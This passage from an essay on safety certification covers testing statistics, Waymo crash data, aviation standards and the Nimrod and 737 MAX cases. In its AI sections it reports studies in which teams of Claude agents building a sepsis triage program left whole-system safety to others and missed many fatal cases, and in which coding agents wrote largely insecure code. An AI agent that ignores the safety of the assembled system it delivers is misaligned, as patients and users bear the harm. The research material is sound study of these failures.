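Engineers can also prevent some interactions instead of trying to foresee them. Proofs about a component usually assume that other components cannot alter its program, overwrite its data or take all the processor's time. Partitioning enforces these assumptions through a kernel such as seL4 or similar controls on the wiring that carries messages. Programs can still exchange data, but only along channels the designers have chosen. Rushby calls the result composability, meaning that the properties of each subsystem still hold when others are added to the same machine.

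The US Federal Aviation Administration certified only aeroplanes, engines and propellers in 2007, when Rushby examined whether authorities could approve components separately and accept any aircraft built from them. A supplier could carry some evidence about reusable software from one aircraft to the next, but could not get an operating system certified on its own.

The usual explanation for certifying an aircraft as a whole is that safety is a property of the whole aircraft. Rushby accepts this but argues that a safety argument for the whole could still rest largely on separately certified parts. He attributes the current practice to the way engineers design systems and to the limits of current methods of reasoning about components.

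One limit is that parts also interact through the physical machine. A thrust reverser has doors that redirect the engine's exhaust to slow the aircraft after landing. While the doors are unlatched, the engine must not deliver more than idle thrust, or the exhaust could blow them off. The reverser's controller must therefore send the engine's controller a signal, but studying only the data the two computers exchange could not reveal the need for it. The dimmed headlamps also affect the detector physically, through the light on the street, and no partition between programs would prevent that. Rushby mentions Concorde's tyres and fuel tanks, which had no software connection. In 2000, debris from a burst tyre led to a ruptured tank and a fatal crash.

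Partial failures are another difficulty. If each of four components can degrade in three ways, there are 81 (3⁴) combinations of degraded behaviour to consider. A degraded component may also degrade another, which then makes the first worse. Rushby proposes ranking faults and guarantees by severity. If a component's own faults are no worse than level 2, and everything it depends on delivers level 2 or better, it must also deliver level 2 or better. Engineers can then check each component against this rule instead of every combination.

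Whole-aircraft certification is a sensible response to these limits, but it does not prove that the safety of a whole can never be established from its parts. The FAA also certifies engines and propellers separately, which suggests that authorities will accept a part when they understand well enough how it affects the rest of the aircraft.

### The same AI model, alone and in a team

Theorems about traces require a description of everything a component might do. Nobody has such a description for a large language model, so researchers have compared AI agents working alone and in groups. An agent here is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a programming environment.

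Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 synthetic patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested the program on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis cases. The researchers told the agents to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The agents could not do both, because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Catching 27 of the 28 cases, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, cost at least $1,445 per patient on average.

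Srinivasan and colleagues compared a lone agent with a team in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders who could not message each other. They tested five versions of Anthropic's Claude, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and arrangement, and every agent in a team ran on the same model as the lone agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the lone agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

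To find out why, the researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the assembled program, discovered that it harmed patients and tried to fix it. Across the five models, lone agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. Controlling for these three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points. The researchers conclude that much of the gap comes from diffusion of responsibility, in which agents stay within their own tasks and leave the safety of the whole to others. The development of Mars Polar Lander had a similar weakness.

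Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one coder responsible for the assembled program and able to change any file. The specification alone hardly affected how often agents tested the program, but it seems to have made them more cautious.

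A team that misses more patients also spends less, so the gap reflects both carelessness and a different choice between two goals. That choice is hard to defend because the task description called a missed case fatal. The model that assessed the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its judgements. The explanation also fitted less well in a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation. In that task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

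The agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments shared a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) instead gave each agent a different user to serve and made the users share a scarce resource. They ran 77 scenarios in four settings, usually 20 times each, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. They compared a team of agents that could message each other with a single coordinator that served every user. The table gives results for two Claude models as percentages of the best achievable outcome.

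| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for merging code before a release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar, with facts spread over several calls | 85 | 70 | 60 | 45 |

In the fourth setting, group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

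The causes varied. With the computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group orders, somebody nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often paid without having received it. At the clinic, messaging sometimes made things worse. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 70% of cases with a messaging channel and 81% without one, when they could still read shared patient notes.

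The coordinator sees every request at once, an advantage unrelated to cooperation. But missing information does not explain every failure. In 80% of the cases where an Opus 5 team failed an urgent patient whose facts had arrived in pieces, some agent had all the facts by the end and the patient still had no timely appointment.

Arrangement can also make a team outperform a coordinator. With three extra instructions, such as booking the patient before ending the call, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 95% of all clinic scenarios, against 84% for the coordinator. The researchers wrote those instructions for the teams, so this does not show that teams are naturally better. Remedies also did not transfer between tasks. A team lead helped with the computing budget, but giving a lead sole control of payment barely helped with the group orders. A check that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages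 did help there.

Both studies support the weaker part of the location claim, since the same model gave safer or more useful results in one arrangement than in another. The studies do not show that this difference is impossible to derive. Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of it to things agents did or failed to do, and could then reduce it by changing the arrangement. But they found this explanation after running the teams, and a certifier would need it before the teams run.

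### What would settle the question

For a system with a complete formal description, a proof or a counterexample settles whether a property carries over. For real systems, it is still unclear how much of the whole's behaviour engineers can predict from the parts and their connections. A fair test would have them write down, before assembly, what each part guarantees and assumes, how the parts connect, and which violations of the system's goals are still possible. Monitors like Black and Koopman's would then record what happened in use, and independent reviewers would sort the violations into those that followed from the descriptions and those that involved something nobody had written down. If nearly all of them followed from the descriptions, authorities would have good grounds to rely on separately approved parts. If many did not, authorities should keep certifying whole systems, however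 well they are partitioned.

The equivalent test for AI agents would measure how a model behaves alone, predict how safe a team of its copies will be in an arrangement nobody has tried, and only then run the team. With present knowledge, the prediction would probably be wrong. Of the five models, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between lone agents and teams on the news recommender, only 3 points, but anyone who had expected a similar gap on sepsis would have been badly wrong. Researchers should also choose at random which teams are assigned to test the assembled program, because so far they have mostly observed which teams happened to do it.

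## How much can testing and operating experience show?

The records of a car's development would matter much less if engineers could measure its safety the way they measure its top speed. The assurance case for the braking car includes the claim of a failure rate of at most one in 100,000 encounters with a pedestrian. A test team could check that rate directly by driving the finished car at dummies and counting the failures.

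Suppose the car fails in a fraction *p* of encounters, and no encounter affects the next. It passes one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A bad car can pass by luck, so the team wants enough trials that a car with failure rate *p* would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3 and, for small *p*, the denominator is about −*p*, so the team needs about 3/*p* trials. After *n* trials without a failure, the team can claim with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*.

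The claim for the braking car therefore needs 300,000 trials without a failure. At 50 a day, that would take more than 16 years, and one failure would raise the number to about 470,000. A week on the track, with 300 clean trials, supports a claim that the failure rate is no more than one in 100.

These figures assume that the trials resemble real use, that the car stays the same, and that the testers recognise every failure. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) stresses that a failure rate describes a system under a stated pattern of use, not the software alone. If all 300,000 trials took place on dry days, they would not show how the car performs in rain.

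Testers can save effort by concentrating on difficult cases if they correct for how rare those cases are. Suppose 1% of encounters happen on wet nights and the car fails only then. A failure rate of one in 1,000 on wet nights is one in 100,000 overall, so 3,000 wet-night trials would be enough. But this works only if the car never fails in the other 99% of encounters, which wet-night trials cannot show.

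### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation sets a far stricter target of one failure in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure condition. To support that rate for one condition, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, which would take a hundred aircraft flying day and night about 3,400 years. Even if the fleet in Rushby's calculation completed its 10 million hours without a catastrophe, its record would support only a rate 300 times worse than the target. The target is low enough that the failure should not occur in the fleet's lifetime, so engineers cannot measure the rate from the fleet's record either.

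The target is still not absurdly strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that meeting the target would leave about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from a single critical system in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years of service.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait for the first failure of a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years. Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts.

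One way to estimate reliability is to extrapolate from the bugs that testers have already fixed. In one experimental program, fixes had reduced failures from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw similar diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system, where nearly 12 times as much testing multiplied the average time to failure by less than four. Returns diminish because the faults that often cause failures show up first, and the remaining ones rarely cause any. In a study of large IBM products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use.

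The other shortcut is to have three teams write the same program and let the three versions vote. Testers could then test each version separately and calculate how often two would fail together, but only if the versions fail independently. If each failed once in a million runs, two would fail together about three times in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Different programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone. Testers therefore have to run the whole voting system to find out how often the versions fail together, which takes as long as before.

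Testing can show that a system meets a strict reliability target if the system rarely has to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and a laboratory can run each input in a tenth of a second, the 114 years of testing with 10,000 copies fall to 16 months with one copy. Emergency shutdown systems come closest to this case. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not let designers assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, and testers can support a claim of that rate with 30,000 trials without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the wider system so that the software doesn't need to be more reliable than this, for example by adding a separate safety mechanism.

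### What 271 million driverless miles show

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study from the RAND Corporation, applied the same calculation to driverless cars. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show at 95% confidence that a car is no worse, its makers would have to drive

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, they would have to continue until about 96 people had died, which would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

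On a mailing list for safety engineers, the software researcher Derek Jones called the 400 years "just silly" and asked why anyone would use only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow cars onto the roads in large numbers, not whether cars already there have proved safe. A large fleet does collect evidence quickly, as Jones says, but an authority that relies on that evidence has already exposed the public to the risk it wanted to measure.

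Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. The table compares Waymo's crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
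| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

All three differences are statistically significant. Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58, and in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where 93 were expected. The totals include crashes that other drivers caused. They also include any effects of the car's parts on each other, whether or not the designers foresaw them, which testing a single component can't show.

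Waymo does not report deaths separately because the mileage is still too low for a statistical comparison. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance. Even a fleet with no deaths would therefore fall just short of showing, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was lower than that of human drivers.

Waymo's methods come from peer-reviewed papers by its own researchers. The latest, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), that study found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and an earlier one, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction has hardly changed since then, while the mileage has grown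 almost fortyfold. Waymo must report these crashes to the federal regulator, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the analysis. Using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance.

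This is strong evidence that the fleet is safer than average human driving where it operates, but weaker evidence that it would be safer elsewhere. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. The reduction in injury crashes varies from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, mostly because human drivers crash at different rates in the two cities. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it does not show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver.

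### What a software update does to the count

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the system stays the same, but Waymo's 271 million miles combine many software releases. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, which can make the system worse by any amount. On a strict reading, the mileage count therefore restarts at zero with each release.

Pooling miles from different releases is common in road safety research, and Waymo defends it because splitting the miles into smaller groups reduces statistical power. The fleet had driven more than 220 million miles by March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), so it now adds roughly 4 million a week. At that pace, a new release would need about 16 months to drive 275 million miles, and Waymo would probably have replaced it by then.

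For more common outcomes, the wait is much shorter. About 14 million clean miles, or less than a month of driving, could be enough to show that a new release causes fewer serious injuries than human drivers. It is harder to tell whether a release is worse than the one before. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, the fleet would have about 23 in a month instead of 11, and the company would probably notice. If it doubled the rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the expected number in a month would rise from about 0.2 to 0.4, so most months would pass without such a crash either way.

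Before each release, Waymo evaluates the new software against its own acceptance criteria. It treats the crash data as a check on this procedure, and says that good results build confidence that the procedure will also work in new areas. This is a reasonable way to use a pooled record as process evidence. Miles driven by last year's software provide little direct evidence about today's, but they do show that the company's way of developing and approving software has produced safe releases so far.

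Certification has been slow to adapt to frequent updates. *Rethinking Certification for Higher Trust and Ethical Safeguarding of Autonomous Systems* (Kusnirakova and Buhnova, 2023) reviewed standards and guidance for automated driving and found only seven documents that provide for updating a certified system without repeating the whole certification.

### Adding what engineers already believe

Before a car drives its first mile, its engineers have analysed hazards, proved properties of the software and run simulations. The calculations so far ignore this evidence, but Bayesian statistics can combine it with the results of testing.

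An assessor states a prior belief about the failure rate and uses Bayes' theorem to update it as results come in. Littlewood and Strigini show that if the assessor starts from a particular kind of complete ignorance, a system that has run for *t* hours without a failure has a 50% chance of running for another *t* hours without one. A thousand hours without a failure therefore give a 50% chance of a thousand more, but almost no assurance that the system will run for a billion hours without failing.

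Bayes' theorem needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and even an assessor who knows something about the system rarely holds such detailed beliefs. If the assessor fills the gaps with a convenient curve, its shape can determine the result when there are hardly any failures to learn from. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoid this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the car meets its design goal", and the method finds the least favourable set of probabilities that fits it.

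Suppose the design goal ε is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, the assessor believes with probability θ that the car meets it, and the claim to support is that the car is no worse than human drivers, whose rate is *p*. In the worst case, a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and any other car is only just worse than human drivers. After *n* miles without a death, the probability that the claim is true is at least

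θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

θ = 90% is like having 1,000 car designs, of which 900 meet the goal and 100 are slightly worse than human drivers. After 69 million miles each, about 893 of the good designs and 47 of the bad ones would still have no deaths. A design with no deaths would therefore have a 95% chance (893 in 940) of being a good one. The prior belief reduces the distance needed from 275 million miles to 69 million.

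The result depends heavily on how confident the assessor was at the start:

| Confidence before road testing that the car meets its goal | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts with 50% confidence gains almost nothing from that prior belief, while one who starts with 95% does not need to drive at all. Strigini likewise argues that, for strong claims in general, confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on how much confidence people could justify beforehand.

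If someone dies during the test, this method can also require far more miles than the classical method, which uses no prior. Suppose the assessor has 90% prior confidence that the car meets its goal and thinks the best achievable rate is one death in 10¹⁵ miles, a figure that Zhao and colleagues use as an illustration. After one death, the formula requires about 1.6 billion miles, against 435 million for the classical method. A manufacturer can't switch to the classical method at that point just because it requires fewer miles. The requirement is higher because the assessor's prior belief allows that a car that meets its goal may be almost perfect. Such a car would hardly ever kill anyone, so the death counts heavily against the belief that the car meets its goal.

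Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior belief on a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods even if the rest of the car uses machine learning. The prior belief could also come from the development process, but Littlewood and Strigini show that a development method's record builds confidence slowly. If a method has succeeded in all *n* earlier projects and an assessor knows nothing else about it, the chance that the next project succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). To justify a 90% chance, the company needs eight comparable successes in a row. A project counts as a success only if its product really had the very low failure rate, which somebody could know only after years of operation.

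### Attackers choose the inputs

Security is hard to assess this way because the statistics are valid only if tests involve the same mix of situations as real use, and an attacker picks a situation in which the car fails.

Suppose the brake controller accepts commands made of 32 binary digits, and one of the 4.3 billion possible commands disables the brakes. If testers send a million random commands, they have about a 0.02% chance of sending that one. If they see no failures, they can correctly report that fewer than three random commands in a million cause a failure. But an attacker who has read the software can send the bad command deliberately and disable the brakes every time.

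Failures caused by an attack are also not independent. A worn connector affects one car at a time, but somebody who finds the bad command can send it to every connected car on the same day. Years without a successful attack may only mean that nobody has looked hard enough, and the record loses most of its value as evidence once somebody publishes the method. Zhao therefore treats a reliability claim as supplementing a security argument, not replacing it.

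Testing still helps with security. If hired experts spend 500 hours attacking the brake controller and fail, the manufacturer learns something about how much skill and time an attack requires. But it can't tell from this how often attacks will succeed, because that depends on who will want to attack the car and what they will know.

Proof is more useful against attackers than it is for pedestrians in the rain. If engineers prove that no command can disable the brakes while the car is moving, an attacker can't do it by choosing an unusual command. The attacker then has to break one of the proof's assumptions, for example by accessing the controller's memory through the diagnostic socket.

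## Do documented processes and competent designers give safer systems?

Neither testing nor years of flying can show that flight software fails less than once in a billion hours, yet for decades authorities have approved airliners that depend on such software. Their confidence comes largely from records, methods and the developers' competence. Putzer and Wozniak rely on the same three kinds of evidence. There has been surprisingly little empirical research on whether such evidence predicts safety.

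### Aviation's good record

The best support comes from airliners. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, reports that more than 22,000 certified jets are in service and that no aircraft has been lost in passenger service because of a software failure. Software has also prevented crashes. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, credits the largest recent improvement in aircraft safety to systems that warn pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, which used to cause half of all aviation deaths.

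The lesser failures that occurred are also evidence for DO-178. Rushby reports that essentially all of them came from wrong requirements and none from programming errors, so the standard seems to achieve its purpose of producing correct software.

However, other causes could explain the same record. Few companies build aircraft systems, and most have long experience and a strong safety culture. Boeing and Airbus have traditionally supervised their suppliers closely. Each generation of aircraft resembles the last, and investigators study every accident so that engineers can learn from it. Pilots also recover aircraft when the software goes wrong. Daniels mentions a Boeing 777 that a faulty sensor unit threw off course near Perth. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally.

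Outsourcing could have made it possible to tell some of these causes apart. By 2011 manufacturers were moving much of their software work to companies with no tradition of safety culture, while the standard stayed the same. If incidents had then become more common, culture would probably explain much of the earlier good record. But the companies do not publish their internal data, so outsiders learn about a flaw only when it causes an incident.

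Rushby offers a way to express what a good process could prove. Call software perfect if it would never cause a safety failure, however long it ran. That takes the right specification as well as correct code. The chance of failure is then limited by a product:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

British-style nuclear regulation assumes that the software is imperfect and uses testing to show that its probability of failure is small. Aviation assumes that imperfect software will fail, so the development process has to make imperfection extremely unlikely.

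Taken at face value, the absence of crashes would mean that a Level A process leaves a one-in-a-billion chance of a dangerous flaw. Rushby doubts this because several incidents involved software that had flown for far less than a billion hours, which suggests a failure rate of around one in 10 million hours or worse. Manufacturers also test complete aircraft so heavily that testing alone may bring the second factor below one in 1,000, which leaves about one in 10,000 for the process. The calculation is rough and mixes rates per hour with probabilities per use. If it is even approximately right, the process is impressive but 100,000 times weaker than the crash record suggests.

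### Level A and Level B

Comparing software levels within aviation avoids some of these confounding factors. If the extra checks at Level A work, Level A software should contain fewer faults than Level B software.

*Air Vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt* (German and Mooney, 2001) describes the analysis of avionics code with tools that examine a program without running it. Rushby calls the result disappointing because the analysts found many anomalies and no discernible difference in their rates between the two software levels. He suggests that suppliers may write both kinds of software the same way and merely test Level A more.

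In *Thorough Test Suite?*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Daniels (2019) disputes that the comparison tests the standard. In about 1996, Daniels led one of the teams that analysed the software, which was for the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft. Because of time pressure, the teams examined most of the code before it had been through DO-178B verification. The two levels differ mainly in verification, so code examined before that stage should look alike at both levels even if Level A works perfectly. The anomalies also ranged from potentially catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes in documents. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for either side.

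In the same analysis, anomalies ranged from four per thousand lines, in a program written in SPARK, to 500 per thousand, in a C program. SPARK is a restricted programming language designed to make code easy to verify. A single SPARK program cannot show whether the low rate was due to the language or its programmers, although Daniels also reports that a similar process typically left less than one defect per thousand lines.

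The supplier of the worst program had never made safety-critical software and had hired a single contractor to write it. The engineer who checked compliance for the aviation authority rejected the program, and the manufacturer bought a replacement from another supplier. Here the process made the aircraft safer by keeping out an incompetent supplier, and counting faults in approved software would not reveal that benefit.

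In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway ask what it means for a standard to work. It might work through this kind of gatekeeping, by giving certifiers the power to block bad systems. It might also teach developers good practice, prevent particular known mistakes, or limit uncertainty about how a system will behave. Graydon and Holloway point out that safety standards rarely state in testable form which of these effects they claim to have.

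They also reject the argument that aviation's safety record shows that standards work. Careful developers may both comply with standards and build safe systems, in which case the safety comes from their care. Several participants at the 2014 workshop on which their paper is based thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards. If so, a standard helps weaker teams most, and a study of leading aircraft suppliers could miss most of its effect.

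Graydon and Holloway call reliance on an untested standard an experiment, which is unplanned as long as nobody collects the right data. Planning such an experiment is difficult because serious accidents are too rare to compare, companies fear that their fault records will help competitors or lawyers, and the volunteers researchers can easily recruit are students.

### Do better programmers write safer programs?

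For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the main trial of a million tests. Some versions failed on the same tests, which undermined the case for voting between versions.

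The students worked from the same specification in the same programming language, and each version passed 200 acceptance tests. The specifications and test certificates would therefore have looked much the same for every version. But in the million tests, six versions never failed, while the worst failed 9,656 times. Passing 200 tests shows only that a program probably fails in fewer than about 1.5% of cases, which leaves room for such differences.

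At least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight versions failed together on two inputs. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more versions, and these shared faults often came from gaps in mathematical knowledge. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always with rounded numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as zero.

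Experience did not reliably prevent such mistakes. The most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at JPL, wrote a program that shared several faults with others. To protect the programmers' identities, Knight and Leveson did not publish who wrote which version, so readers can't calculate whether experience predicted reliability. Even if they could, only two programmers had more than five years of experience. The researchers also imposed no development method, so the experiment shows how much programs can differ after the same acceptance procedure, but not how a DO-178 process would have affected those differences.

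Later experiments used security tasks to examine experience more directly. Acar and colleagues (2017), in *Security Developer Studies with GitHub Users*, gave 307 programmers the same tasks. Years of experience were related to how well their code worked and how secure it was, but being a professional rather than a student, or having a background in security, made no significant difference. Oliveira and colleagues (2018), in *API Blindspots*, showed 109 developers code containing library functions that are easy to misuse. Neither experience nor expertise predicted who would notice the danger.

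The client's requirements seem to matter more. In a field study of password storage, Naiakshina and colleagues (2019) hired freelance developers to write the registration code for a website. Like the students in earlier laboratory studies, the freelancers generally did not store passwords securely unless the client had asked for it.

These were short tasks without colleagues or reviewers, so they probably understate what a competent team achieves. They are still evidence against relying on the usual competence file, which records qualifications and job titles. A company would learn more about its developers by giving them a sample task with a hidden flaw. It should first make sure that its requirements mention security. Somebody has to write and review those requirements, which supports part of the process view.

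### Nimrod and the 737 MAX

A British military Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a hot air duct. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, and an independent adviser had accepted it. Rushby summarises the official review as finding the safety case "worthless".

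Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led that review, reported in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for about 30 years. Preparing the safety case became a paperwork exercise that left many hazards open or unclassified. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss.

The Boeing 737 MAX had been through a much stricter process. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor caused a control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The program did what its designers had specified. Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the company's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that would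 sound at the same time. The integrity level of the braking car depends on a similar guess about drivers.

In *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a textbook chapter, the security engineer Ross Anderson places much of the blame on the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, which had come to see its role as supporting Boeing. It had let the company's engineers take over much of the evaluation and certification. This arrangement makes some sense because, as Rushby explained in 2011, a company's own engineers know its systems better than an outsider can, and there are more of them. But their employer, whose work they are checking, can put pressure on them.

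One can still say that no programming error has destroyed an airliner in passenger service, because MCAS, the flight-control software involved in the 737 MAX crashes, met its requirements. But those crashes make that statement much less reassuring about software safety.

*Safety Work versus the Safety of Work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) explains how an organisation can keep doing safety work for years without noticing that it doesn't reduce danger. Safety work is everything an organisation does in the name of safety, such as audits, meetings and reports, while the safety of work is whether people get hurt. Safety work can reassure managers, satisfy a regulator or demonstrate compliance to a customer. These are real benefits to the organisation, even when the work changes nothing physical.

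Anderson describes a similar case in medicine. Two infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into patients' veins, had the same model name, but a nurse had to press "2" to increase the dose on one and "5" on the other. Selling different devices as one product is a common way to reduce compliance costs. The US Food and Drug Administration budgeted about half a day of engineering effort per device and examined only the paperwork, so its reviewers were unlikely to notice the difference.

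Defenders of the process view reply that these were failures to follow the process. They are right about Nimrod, and Haddon-Cave's conclusion supports them. But this reply makes the process view harder to test, because after any accident someone can find a step that somebody performed badly. Graydon and Holloway distinguish a standard as written from a standard as companies apply it. Passengers depend on the standard as applied, including the hurried meetings and the assumption that an old aircraft must be safe.

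The reply does not help an assessor either, who has to judge from the records whether the work was any good. Their value as evidence depends on how often unsafe projects also produce good records. Suppose 95% of safe projects and 80% of unsafe projects have a complete file, and the assessor was 90% confident beforehand that a project was safe. A complete file raises that confidence to only 91%, but an incomplete one lowers it to 69%. These percentages are invented, but the asymmetry is realistic as long as a complete file is easy to produce. On such figures, process records are better at exposing bad projects, like the C program on the C-130J, than at showing that a project is good.

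### When AI agents write the code

All three kinds of evidence change when an AI agent writes the software. Google reports that agents generate 75% of its new code. An agent leaves a record of every file it read and every test it ran, which is more than most human teams can offer. But it has no work history or qualifications for an assessor to examine. A company can instead give the agent the same job hundreds of times and count how often the result is good, which is impractical with people.

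Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 versions of the launch program. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those 48 never failed in a million further tests. The agents' versions failed 387 times on average, compared with 702 for the students' versions, though the students had far less experience than professional programmers.

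The agents also made the same mistakes as each other. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many versions used the circle that passes through three points, but the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them, which can be smaller. Using different agent systems gave little protection, since 87 of 158 pairs of faulty versions from different systems failed on exactly the same inputs. This fits the conclusion of Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) that minor differences in how human programmers develop software do little to prevent shared faults.

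Ron and colleagues also had the versions vote in groups of three, which reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. They consider this strong evidence that the technique is useful. But much of the gain comes from outvoting one bad version that failed 10,469 times. Discarding that version would have reduced the average to 173.

Security is harder for the agents than geometry. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents 450 programming tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. The instructions describe what the code should do but never mention security. Hidden tests check whether the code works and whether it withstands an attack. Six leading models produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5, the best of them on security, produced code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%.

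The researchers ran the tasks again on four of the models, with one added sentence asking for secure code. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works, with reminder | Works and is secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1 | 24.7 | 87.6 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3 | 22.0 | 91.8 | 37.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1 | 21.3 | 87.6 | 38.2 |
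| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6 | 18.0 | 70.4 | 19.1 |

Three of the models, rather like the freelancers with the passwords, could do considerably better when reminded about security, but most of their code remained insecure. The reminder helped least where security depends on a policthat the code does not contain. Without the reminder, the six models together secured 34.3% of tasks involving memory errors, which a programmer can prevent with a local check, but only 0.7% of tasks in which the program had to withhold certain information. For those tasks, the agent would need information about who will use the system and what they may see, the kind of information that, on the systems view, component designers are likely to lack.

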